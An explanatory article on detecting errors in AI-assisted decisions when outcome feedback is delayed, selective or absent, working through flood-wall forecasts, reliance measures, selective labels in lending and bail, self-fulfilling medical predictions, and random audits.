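# Detecting and correcting errors in AI-assisted decisions when feedback is delayed or absent

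## What does it mean to decide with AI and get no corrective feedback?

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model supplies a forecast, a diagnosis or a recommendation, and a person makes the final choice. People usually learn how far to rely on such a tool as they would with a human adviser, by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. Corrective feedback is information that arrives after a decision and shows whether the advice or the decision was wrong. It depends on ground truth, the correct answer or actual outcome used to judge the advice. For many of the questions people now put to AI tools, ground truth arrives years late, only in some cases, or never. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people learned to rely more on an accurate chatbot than on an inaccurate one only when the experimenters showed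 them the right answers.

Take a coastal city that must choose between two flood walls this year. Its planners have an AI forecast for 2060, with an 80% chance that the sea will rise by less than half a metre and a 20% chance that it will rise by more. The low wall costs $100 million and copes with the smaller rise. The high wall costs $250 million and copes with either. If the city builds low and the sea rises by more than half a metre, flooding will do $2 billion of damage. (These figures are invented, and they ignore discounting, repairs and the option of building in stages.)

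By 2060 the wall will be about 30 years old, most of the planners will have retired, and nobody will be running the 2026 version of the model. Anyone will be able to read the sea level off a gauge, but a single reading can't show whether 20% was the right number to give in 2026, and nobody will be able to measure how the city would have grown behind the other wall.

### Bad forecasts, bad decisions and bad luck

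The low wall's expected cost, on the planners' figures, is $100 million plus 20% of $2 billion, or $500 million. The high wall costs $250 million whether or not the larger rise happens. The high wall is therefore the better choice, and would remain so at any chance of the larger rise above 7.5%, the point where the expected damage equals the extra $150 million of construction.

The tool's output is wrong if 20% misstates what the evidence available in 2026 supports. If the model mishandled some tide-gauge records and the evidence supports 3%, the low wall was the better buy, and the city overspent by following the forecast. If the evidence supports 40%, the output is about as far off, but the city should still build the higher wall.

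The planners can also make a bad decision from a good forecast. They might read "80% likely to stay under half a metre" as "will stay under half a metre" and build low. Hill (2026) describes a slower way to make the same mistake in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, a theoretical article about organisations. An AI system summarises an analysis accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive signs it off, but the caveats are lost during the process. Nobody has made an obvious blunder, but the executive commits the money without adequate grounds for doing so.

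A sound decision can also have a bad outcome by chance. Suppose the city builds high, the sea rises by 30 centimetres, and a newspaper in 2060 calculates that the city wasted $150 million. By the planners' own numbers, this was the most likely result, but the decision was still sound. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) judges a decision by whether it had the best expected payoff given the information the person had. In its example, someone who sees a weather forecast and packs an umbrella has not decided badly just because the day stays dry.

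### What one outcome can tell about a forecast of 80%

Now suppose instead that the sea does rise past half a metre, which the model had given a 20% chance. This doesn't refute the forecast, because a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. It is still some evidence against the model. A rival model that had given the same outcome a 50% chance assigned it 2.5 times as much probability, so a fair observer should multiply the odds in favour of the rival by 2.5.

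With many forecasts the position changes. If a tool attaches 80% to twenty unrelated events, and the 80% is right each time, then twelve or fewer of them will happen only about 3% of the time. A count that low would be good reason to doubt the tool. Forecasters usually summarise such a record with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

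- forecast 80%, event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- forecast 80%, event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The first is the penalty for reporting the wrong probability, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If the true chance is 80%, a forecast of 80% scores 0.16 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.20. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by reporting something other than their real belief.

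On any one event, though, the bold forecaster will probably score better, with a perfect 0 against 0.04. The honest forecaster can expect to score better only over many cases, and the city will see only one outcome for 2060.

### The forms feedback takes

Feedback can fall short in several ways, and a single decision may suffer from more than one of them.

- **Immediate.** In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, a participant discussed a reasoning question with a chatbot, gave a final answer, and then saw the correct one.
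- **Delayed.** The planners' forecast meets its outcome in 2060, too late to change the wall.
- **Noisy.** A manager hires people on a test that predicts job performance only loosely. Some high scorers do badly, and no single hire says much about the test.
- **Selective.** A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), a theoretical study of how people could learn when to follow an AI tool, assumes that outcomes appear whatever the person decides, and leaves the selective case to future work as significantly harder.
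- **Absent.** A minister asks a model whether last year's sanctions prevented a war. No date in the future will bring the answer.

Feedback on the flood wall is delayed, and it is also noisy because the sea level in 2060 will be a single observation. Some of it is absent, because nobody will ever see how the city would have fared with the other wall.

### Kind and wicked environments

Early in the twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital had a reputation for spotting typhoid before the symptoms were obvious. He felt patients' tongues, predicted typhoid, and was right every time, because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them. In 2001 the psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment, where feedback is missing, poor or misleading, so people learn little from experience or learn the wrong thing. In a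 kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and each outcome can be linked to the judgement that led to it. The physician got prompt and plentiful feedback, and his case shows that frequent feedback can leave a person worse informed than no feedback would.

In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) made the idea more exact by separating the setting where a person learns from the setting where the person applies the lesson, and asking how well the two match. For example, a personnel manager learns from past hires how test scores relate to performance, then uses the test on new applicants. If the two groups differ only by random error, the environment is kind, even if the test is a weak predictor. The environment is wicked if the mismatch is systematic. This can happen because the manager never saw how low scorers would have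 performed, because the local university has lowered its standards and the applicants have changed, or because the company gave its recruits excellent mentors and so made its own prediction come true.

By this classification, as Hogarth and colleagues point out, a very noisy environment can count as kind and still allow worse predictions than some wicked ones. More data can overcome noise, but it often doesn't fix a systematic mismatch between the data and the conditions being predicted, which is the worry about the flood wall. The planners can check the model against the past fifty years of sea levels, but they want to use it for a warmer ocean with different ice sheets. If the record already reflects the physics driving the change, the environment may be kinder than it looks, much as a person can learn the seasons from experience, but the planners can't tell from the record alone whether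 it does.

Kahneman had spent his career documenting faulty intuition, and Klein had spent his documenting expert intuition that worked. When they looked for where they disagreed, they found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for trusting an experienced person's intuition. First, the environment must have high validity, meaning stable relationships between cues a person could identify and the events that follow. Second, the person must have had an adequate chance to learn those relationships through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Firefighters judging whether a building will collapse can meet both conditions, and so can nurses who notice an infection in a premature baby before a blood test detects it. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters meet neither.

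A high-validity environment can still be uncertain. In poker, for example, good play reliably improves the odds even though any one hand may lose. Feeling confident is not a reliable guide, because people have no inner signal that separates a skilled intuition from a lucky guess. Kahneman and Klein also warn about fractionated expertise, where a professional is skilled at some tasks and assumes the skill extends to related ones. A hydrologist who forecasts next week's river levels finds out every week how accurate the forecast was. The confidence this builds can easily carry over to forecasts for 2060, which the hydrologist has had no practice making. Sea-level forecasting probably meets only one of the two conditions, because the physical processes may be regular enough but nobody has had the chance to learn from a series of forty-year forecasts.

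None of this is a reason to prefer the planner to the machine. Statistical models tend to beat human judges when cues are weak, mainly because they use those cues consistently. But Kahneman and Klein list several demanding requirements for a trustworthy algorithm, including a measurable criterion, a body of similar cases, and a low likelihood that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. A forecast for 2060 has trouble meeting at least the last two. So without feedback, both the tool and the person who wants to overrule it remain unproven.

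### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

The planners' calculation used a probability of 20% as if it were known. Decision theorists distinguish situations by how much people know about the possible outcomes and their odds. Under risk, people know both, as in roulette. Under ambiguity, they know the possible outcomes but not the odds, although more information could in principle supply them.

Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that many reasonable people treat ambiguity differently from risk, and that no set of probabilities can explain their choices. In the standard example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow, in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think red is more likely. Yet the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Since both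 bets include yellow, this suggests that they think black is more likely. They are avoiding the bets whose odds they don't know. A planner who distrusts a 20% forecast from a new model, but trusts the same figure from a century of tide records, is doing something similar.

According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, deep uncertainty exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what probabilities to use, or how to value the outcomes. Two residents may accept every number in the forecast and still disagree about whether the city should defend the old harbour or buy out its residents and move them uphill, because they value the outcomes differently. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026), a proposal for how AI assistants should support such decisions, adds that feedback on them tends to be delayed and mixed up with other causes,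 and that the actions are hard to reverse. It also warns that a fluent recommendation can hide the premises it depends on. For example, the recommendation to build the high wall depends as much on somebody's choice of a $2 billion damage figure as on evidence about the sea.

Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that relying on predictions under deep uncertainty can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. This objection applies even to an accurate forecasting tool if the parties to the decision have never agreed on what it should forecast.

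### Measuring reliance

Reliance is how far a person's final decision follows the tool's advice. Researchers measure it in three main ways.

The simplest measure of a tool's influence is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the tool's recommendation. It overstates that influence because it includes cases where the person would have given the same answer unaided. To avoid this, researchers can have people answer before and after seeing the recommendation, and calculate the switch rate. This is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the tool's answer. If a planner initially disagrees with the tool on ten sites and then adopts its answer on four, the switch rate is 40%.

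For numerical estimates researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (tool's estimate − first estimate)

A planner who expects a rise of 30 centimetres, sees a forecast of 70 and settles on 40 has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight is 0.25. The weight is 0 if the planner ignores the tool and 1 if they adopt its number. It is undefined when the planner's first estimate equals the forecast, and erratic when the two are very close. Yes-or-no questions need another measure to capture partial movement. Jones and colleagues recorded the change in participants' confidence as well as whether the chatbot had persuaded them.

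All of these measures require the tool to have given advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) points out that theories of advice-taking also assume this, although designers can now build systems that withhold advice on some cases. More important here, none of the measures uses the right answer, so a researcher can compute a switch rate for the flood wall today. Calling that rate overreliance requires a separate standard, and researchers disagree about which one to use.

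### How much reliance is too much?

By the common definition, people rely appropriately on AI when they accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this definition leads to odd results. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time, its user is right 60% of the time, and the user can't tell which recommendations are wrong. The user should follow the tool every time, but the common definition would count one case in ten as overreliance.

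Guo and colleagues instead start from the switch rate, the probability that a person takes the tool's answer when it differs from their own. They compare it with the switch rate of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two answers and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. A person overrelies on the tool when their switch rate is above the ideal one. The comparison also splits the lost payoff into two parts. Suppose that, in 100 cases, the better of "always follow the tool" and "always follow yourself" gets 70 right and the ideal decision-maker gets 90, so combining the two answers could add up to 20. An actual user gets 74. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the tool exactly as often as this user did, but could choose on which cases, would get 88. The user therefore lost 2 correct answers by following the tool too often or too rarely (reliance loss) and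 14 by following it on the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

Separating how often people follow an AI tool from when they follow it changes what a designer should fix. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and co-workers in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Participants followed the tool more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and general warnings to trust the tool less would not have done much to prevent that.

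Benk and Sokol (2026) think this framing of the problem is applied too broadly. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, they argue that calibrating trust, meaning matching people's trust in a tool to how trustworthy it is, presupposes three things. Somebody must be able to tell whether the tool's output was correct. The standard of judgement must stay the same, although talking to an AI system may change what a person wants. And the decision's goals and options must already be set. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in fog with a storm coming, and a tool correctly identifies the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips on wet ground and suffers a head injury. A study of reliance would record a success, because the recommendation was right and the hiker followed it. It would not examine whether the hiker should have asked for the shortest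 path at all, or should have waited for the fog to lift.

They also argue that the decision-theoretic account works only when the decision problem is already settled, because it assumes known payoffs and an optimal benchmark.

Guo and colleagues wrote two years earlier and so do not reply, but their framework contains part of an answer. Hullman and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that framework, supply more. They judge a choice by the information available, so they don't need the outcome of the case at hand. They do need to know how often the tool and the person are right on cases like this one, which they can learn from other cases. They also ask critics who reject expected payoff as the standard to justify another one with equal rigour. That demand has some force, because a vaguer standard would be hard to justify given the field's record. Of 39 studies they examined that drew conclusions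 about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 had given participants, in at least one condition, enough information to work out what a good decision would be.

Benk and Sokol respond that the demand ties research to one conception of decision-making and excludes the settings of most interest. They prefer to judge a decision by how well its structure reflects the person's goals, but they concede that this standard is hard to apply and that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success. They offer no measure for telling a well-framed decision from a badly framed one.

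The decision theorists have the stronger argument on the first presupposition. A doctor can learn how far to trust a diagnostic tool from patients whose diagnosis later became certain, and apply the lesson to a patient whose diagnosis never will. The flood wall is a harder case because there are no earlier forty-year forecasts from this model to learn from. Guo and colleagues use an imagined experiment with 4,000 decisions, each with a known outcome, to explain how to compute their benchmark. Expected payoffs can still help the planners, though. If rival models' estimates of the chance of a large rise range from 10% to 40%, they all exceed the 7.5% threshold, and the city can build the high wall without knowing which model is right.

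That holds only while everyone accepts the $2 billion and the choice between two walls. Once residents argue for moving the harbour district uphill, Benk and Sokol's objection applies instead of the threshold. The city could not work out which of those plans to compare from a forecast of sea level, even a perfectly calibrated one.

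## Why can the outcomes that do arrive mislead?

The flood wall will produce one outcome, in 2060, while a bank, a court or a training programme gets outcomes every month. These frequent outcomes often don't make it much easier to find out whether an AI tool works, because the tool's advice helps determine whose outcomes anyone sees, and acting on the advice can change those outcomes.

### How a worthless tool earns a good record

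Suppose a training programme for unemployed people has 100 places and 1,000 applicants, and its director uses an AI tool to pick the most promising 100. The tool does no better than random selection, but the training raises anyone's chance of having a steady job a year later from 50% to 80%. After a year, 80 of the 100 have jobs, and the director reports that the tool is 80% accurate. Nobody disputes this figure because nobody has followed the 900 rejected applicants.

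Hogarth and a fellow psychologist, Hillel Einhorn, modelled this problem in 1978 to explain how people become confident in judgement that has little or no validity. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), their review of research on how people decide, summarises the model. In it, a person acts on the cases that look good, sees what happens to them and never learns about the rest. The share of successes depends not only on the quality of the judgement but also on how common success is among all cases (the base rate), the share of cases acted on (the selection ratio) and the effect of the action itself.

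The base rate is the share of people who would succeed anyway. If 80% of the applicants would have found work without help, choosing among them at random would also have looked 80% accurate.

The selection ratio is the share of applicants who get in. A low ratio makes a weak tool look better than it is, though it doesn't change the success rate of a worthless one. Suppose that half of all applicants would do well, and that the tool's scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with later performance. If the programme takes the top half, about 60% of its trainees will do well. If it takes the top tenth, about 71% will, although the tool is the same. A low selection ratio also means that the programme sees how fewer of the applicants turn out.

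The effect of the action fooled the director. Einhorn and Hogarth found a wide range of conditions under which these factors let people become and stay overconfident in poor judgement. Ordinary habits of thought make this easier, since people tend to count events that happened and ignore those that didn't, and they seldom look for evidence against their beliefs.

Tracking down the 900 rejected applicants would only make the tool look better. About 450 of them would have jobs, so the director could report a success rate of 80% for the tool's picks and 50% for everyone else. But only the picks were trained, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tool's selection from the effect of the training.

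| Chance of a job after a year | With training | Without training |
|---|---|---|
| People the tool picked | 80% | 50% |
| People the tool rejected | 80% | 50% |

The director has only the top-left and bottom-right figures, but judging the tool requires comparing two figures in the same column. The director can make that comparison by admitting 50 of the rejected applicants at random. About 40 of them will succeed, though the number will usually vary between 34 and 46 by chance. That is the same rate as for the tool's own picks, which shows that the tool isn't finding the people who would do better with training. If it had been good at this, and the rejected applicants had only a 50% chance of success even with training, about 25 of the 50 would have succeeded.

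Testing the tool by giving 50 of the 100 places to random applicants would lead to no fewer jobs if the tool is worthless, and about 15 fewer if it is as good as the director believes.

Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of a waiter in a busy restaurant who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well, and gives those customers better service. If good service brings bigger tips, his predictions will seem correct even if he has no skill. Unlike the director, he sees every customer's outcome. To find out whether he has any skill, he would have to serve some promising tables badly and some unpromising ones well. If his judgement is good, doing so will lose him money. Einhorn and Hogarth doubted that people who understood this would necessarily choose to test their judgement.

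### What a bank can know about the people it rejects

Computer scientists know selective feedback as the problem of selective labels. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, set the problem out formally. For each past loan application there are four quantities:

- *X*, the information on the application, such as income and credit history
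- *D*, which is 1 if the applicant got the loan and 0 if not
- *Y**, which is 1 if the applicant would default on a loan and 0 if not
- *Y*, the default the bank observes, where *Y* = *D* × *Y**

For a rejected applicant, *D* is 0, so *Y* is 0 whatever the value of *Y**. This zero marks a missing outcome, and a bank that read it as a repaid loan would be wrong, because the applicant never received a loan. Bail decisions have the same problem, since a court finds out whether a defendant would have missed the trial or committed another offence only if a judge releases that defendant.

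Say a bank lends to 70% of applicants and 10% of those borrowers default. The default rate if the bank had lent to everyone is

(0.7 × 10%) + (0.3 × the rate among rejected applicants).

Since the unknown rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, the answer lies between 7% and 37%. Another million applications handled in the same way wouldn't narrow that range. Statisticians call a quantity partially identified when even unlimited data of the available kind would only confine it to a range.

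To get a single number, an analyst can assume that outcomes are missing at random. This means that among people with the same information on their applications, those the bank rejected would have defaulted as often as those it accepted. The assumption is strong because it implies that anything else the loan officer noticed, such as an evasive answer at interview, is irrelevant to repayment.

Rambachan and colleagues replace it with a limit on how far the two groups may differ. If rejected applicants are between 0 and 20 percentage points more likely to default than accepted ones, the overall default rate in the example lies between 10% and 16%. The limit might come from a related outcome that the bank can see for both groups, such as defaults on other lenders' loans. If the limit is a guess, the analyst should try several.

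Rambachan and colleagues studied personal-loan applications to a large Australian bank and found that changing the assumed limits made a sizeable difference to which applicants a risk score classed as likely to default. An analyst who ignored the loan officers' private information would have concluded that an existing credit score was more accurate for richer applicants than for poorer ones. The researchers calculated how different rejected applicants would have to be from similar accepted ones for that gap to disappear. No one can tell from the data whether the rejected applicants are that different, but people who know the lending business can at least argue about it.

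Some conclusions need no assumption about the applicants whose outcomes are missing. Suppose a bank accepted 90% of a group of applicants, and 80% of those accepted repaid. At least 72% of the whole group would repay, even if every rejected applicant would have defaulted. A tool that predicts default for everyone in this group is therefore wrong about most of them, and the bank could safely replace that prediction without learning more about the rejected 10%.

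*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to tools that must be both accurate and fair to two groups. The paper shows how to check whether an existing tool could be among the best available for some possible set of missing outcomes. If it could not, the paper constructs a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This result covers one measure of accuracy, the share of wrong classifications, and one measure of fairness, the gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions. Under the missing-at-random assumption, the whole trade-off between accuracy and fairness can be recovered for any measure. The work is still theoretical, so we don't yet know how often real lending or bail records contain enough information to show, without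 further assumptions, that a tool is not among the best available.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Courts have an advantage over the bank because many assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses this variation in a method called contraction, which compares a tool with human decision-makers without guessing anyone's missing outcome.

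To see how it works, give two judges 100 defendants each, by lot. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 go on to miss court or commit an offence. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 do. Now take the lenient judge's 90 and have the tool detain the ten it rates as most dangerous. If seven of those ten were among the 18, the tool leaves 80 people at liberty with 11 failures, against the strict judge's 15. Every figure is a real outcome, because the lenient judge released all 90. (A real comparison would need far more than 100 cases per judge.)

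Contraction can test a tool only on the people it would detain in addition to those the most lenient judge detained. It can't test a tool that would release someone whom even that judge detained. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, describes a bail study in which judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. In simulations, following the algorithm could cut crime (mostly failures to appear in court) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. But part of the simulated gain comes from releasing people the judges had detained, whose outcomes the researchers had to assume. The evidence that judges released many high-risk defendants is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the improvement.

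Economists also use the difference between judges to estimate the failure rate among defendants whom one judge would release and the other would detain. In the example, the lenient judge released ten more people and had three more failures, which suggests a rate of about 30% for this group, well above the 20% among everyone the lenient judge released. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to this method, requires that courts assign cases at random and that the choice of judge affect the outcome only through the decision being studied. A strict judge who also orders more drug tests would break the second condition. When a court has many judges, the release rate of a judge with few cases is a noisy measure of leniency and can bias the result. The guide recommends an estimator designed to remove that bias.

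Judges may also differ in skill. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example in which 600 of every 1,000 defendants were negligent and 400 were careful. The best judge finds 570 of the negligent defendants liable and 20 of the careful ones. The worst finds 330 of the negligent defendants liable and 180 of the careful ones. Overall, the best judge finds 59% of defendants liable and the worst finds 51%, so from those rates alone the best judge looks like a slightly stricter version of the worst.

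In the example, a careful person has a 10% chance of being negligent in future, which rises to 20% after a wrongful finding of liability. Suppose for simplicity that the verdict has no effect on negligent people. Per 1,000 defendants, the better judge then finds 80 more people liable overall but fewer careful people, which prevents 16 cases of future negligence. A researcher who divided 16 by 80 would wrongly conclude that being found liable cuts a person's chance of later negligence by 20 percentage points, when it never lowers that chance.

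Researchers who are unwilling to assume that judges differ only in leniency often have to settle for bounds. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) considers a policy that would make the stricter 90% of judges release as many people as the most lenient tenth do. Among defendants whom judges already release, 32.9% of Black defendants and 26.9% of white defendants commit misconduct before trial. Among those the policy would newly release, the estimated rates are at least 44.9% and 35.7%. Assuming that the new group would behave like the old one would therefore underestimate misconduct by at least 12 percentage points for Black defendants and 8.8 for white defendants. The bounds do not show how far above these minimums the rates would be, or whether the extra liberty would be worth the additional misconduct.

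### Predictions that make themselves true

The New York physician who spread typhoid with his hands while diagnosing it made his own predictions come true. A hospital that acts on a statistical model's predictions can also make them come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because the treatment has side effects. It reserves the therapy for those with the best chance of surviving six months. Researchers build a model from past records, and it correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. The centre therefore stops treating these patients, even though fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy.

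Some invented numbers show why the records would not prompt concern. When the centre treated everyone, 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 of 100 with fast-growing tumours survived six months. Under the new policy, only the slow group gets the therapy. Seventy of them still survive, but only 30 of the fast group do. Twenty more people have died within six months, and the survival gap that the model predicted has grown from 20 percentage points to 40.

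Hospitals commonly check such a model with a statistic called the AUC. It is the chance that the model gives a better prognosis to a randomly chosen survivor than to a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In this example the AUC rises from about 0.60 to 0.70 after the harmful policy begins, so the hospital's monitoring would show an improvement.

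A model that helps patients can also appear to get worse. If a model flags people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors give them a drug that works, fewer of those people have heart attacks. Outcomes in the high-risk and low-risk groups become more alike, so the AUC falls even though the model is saving lives. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw the model.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove these results for a simplified setting where the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one. Their simulations produced harmful, self-fulfilling models even with treatment effects of ordinary size, sometimes with a rise in AUC of more than 0.1. The simulations can't show how common the problem is in hospitals.

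Checking whether the predicted percentages are right would help a little. The model predicted 50% survival for fast-growing tumours, but only 30% of those patients survive after the change, and a check should reveal the gap. But the usual response to such a drop is to retrain the model on recent data. The new version would correctly predict 30%, and the policy would stay in place. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model's percentages are right both before and after its introduction, it has not changed any patient's chances, so it has been useless for deciding on treatment. A model should be judged by whether patients do better when their doctors have it than when they don't.

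### How slowly outcomes teach

Even without missing outcomes or self-fulfilling predictions, results accumulate slowly. Suppose a company makes one important decision a month with an AI tool, always learns the correct answer, and wants to know whether the tool is right 70% of the time or only 60%. A year of decisions is too few to tell, because over twelve cases a 60% tool has a better than one-in-three chance of doing at least as well as a 70% tool.

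A conventional statistical test would keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%, counting errors in both directions, and have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of cases it needs is

*n* = [1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 180.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. At one decision a month, 180 cases take 15 years. The company would need about 740 cases, or about 60 years, to distinguish 65% from 60%, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

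That calculation compares one tool with a fixed standard of 60%. If the company is comparing two tools and tries each on a different set of cases, it needs about 360 cases for each. Running both tools on the same cases would be better, because the company would then have to study only the cases where they disagree. The calculation also counts only cases with known outcomes. If only half of the company's decisions ever produce one, it needs 360 decisions to get 180 such cases, and the half that resolve may not resemble the rest. The supplier will probably have replaced the model long before the company collects that many.

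Pooling results from many users provides feedback sooner, but it can mislead because a tool may not perform equally well everywhere. A hundred hospitals with one case a month each would collect 180 cases in under two months, but the combined results could hide poor performance at some of them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. A hospital that relied on accuracy figures from elsewhere could have missed this poor performance.

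Laboratory studies can overestimate how well people judge when feedback is delayed or absent. *Man and machine* points out that in some experiments on predicting reoffending, participants learned immediately after each case whether they had been right, which judges do not. Studies without this feedback found considerably lower human accuracy.

### Random audits

An organisation can get some of the missing feedback from a random audit. It selects cases at random, puts extra effort into establishing the truth about them, and compares the truth with the tool's answers. (Seeded cases, whose answers the organisation already knows, are used to test whether people catch errors.) Random selection matters because auditors who choose their own cases will look at suspicious ones, which helps them find errors but gives a poor estimate of how many there are.

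A tool can make many errors even if an audit finds none. If a tool is wrong 1% of the time, the chance that 300 randomly chosen cases contain no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So an audit of 300 such cases that finds no errors gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. As a rule of thumb, this bound is 3 divided by the number of cases. An agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year with an error rate just under 1% would make nearly 1,000 wrong decisions a year.

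The bound also holds only if the auditors recognise every error they see. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to about 2%. It also applies to the average across all applicants, and the bound for a small group can be much higher. If only 15 of the 300 audited applicants live in rural areas, the upper bound for rural applicants is about 18%, even though the audit found no errors. An agency that worries about a small group therefore has to audit that group separately.

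Audits are more useful when combined with a cheap but imperfect check on every case. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) studies how to measure the performance of AI agents when another AI model grades their work. The grader makes more mistakes in some situations than in others. Estimates of performance that adjusted for the grader's past error rates were off by 0.08 to 0.19 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers established the truth for a random 12% of cases and used it to correct the grader's scores, the average error fell to about 0.02.

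In that setting an audit takes only time. In lending or bail, an audit means making a different decision, such as granting a loan that the bank would have refused. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) works out when a lender should do this. In the model all applicants look alike, and the lender doesn't know what share of them will repay. The lender earns or loses money, and learns more about that share, only when it grants a loan.

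Wei shows that if a lender cares less about future profits than present ones, its best policy is a cutoff that gets stricter as evidence builds up. Early on, the lender should accept applicants who look slightly unprofitable, because it learns from their results. Once the group's estimated profitability falls below the cutoff, the lender stops lending, learns nothing more, and so never has a reason to start again. A lender following this optimal policy could permanently shut out a group of reliable borrowers after an unlucky early run. If the lender instead cares about the average result over an unlimited future, the best policy always leaves some chance of acceptance, however bad the record. Real lenders can tell applicants apart and operate for a limited time, but they also have to weigh present profits against what future applicants might gain from the knowledge.

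Test loans can harm borrowers as well as lenders, because a borrower who defaults ends up with a damaged credit record. A court that released defendants by lot to measure a risk score would expose other people to crimes. Detaining defendants by lot would mean jailing them for research without learning how they would have behaved if released. The training programme can use random selection more easily because it has more applicants than places, and a lottery for some of the places is arguably as fair as any other method.

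Where full random selection is unacceptable, an organisation can select at random only among cases close to the cutoff, where the tool's scores give little reason to prefer accepting or rejecting. This limits the harm, but the organisation learns nothing about the people whom the tool rejects most confidently. A bank can also make its test loans small, provided that people repay small loans much as they repay large ones.

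### Randomising who gets the advice

Randomising the advice is often easier than randomising the decision. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an algorithm that produces risk scores and recommendations for people who have just been arrested. A judge decided whether to release each person without payment or require cash bail, and saw the PSA's output in only a randomly chosen subset of cases. The judge still made every decision, so no one was released or jailed at random.

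A trial like this also avoids part of the selective-labels problem. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 arrested people, and judges can only release or detain them. Without advice, judges release 700 people, of whom 560 stay out of trouble. With advice, they release 740, of whom 600 do. Nobody knows how many of each 1,000 would stay out of trouble if released, but random assignment makes that number, *N*, the same in both halves, apart from chance. The judges therefore detain *N* − 560 people unnecessarily without advice and *N* − 600 with it, so the advice prevents 40 unnecessary detentions, whatever *N* is. In both halves, 140 released people get into trouble, so the advice did not reduce safety.

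Imai and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed preliminary data from the Dane County trial. Giving the judge the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what arrested people did afterwards. It may have led to more lenient decisions for women, whatever their risk, and stricter ones for men whom the PSA rated as risky. The evidence for these differences is weak because the data were preliminary and the analysis covered several subgroups.

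The follow-up, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), compared decisions by the judge alone, by the judge with the PSA, and by the PSA alone. The PSA-alone decisions are harder to evaluate because no court had let the algorithm decide, and outcomes are missing where it recommended release and the judge did not. According to *Man and machine*, the PSA's recommendations had a higher error rate than the judge's unaided decisions, and in particular would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have reoffended. So in this county, replacing the judge with the algorithm would probably have made decisions worse, and giving the judge its recommendations made little difference.

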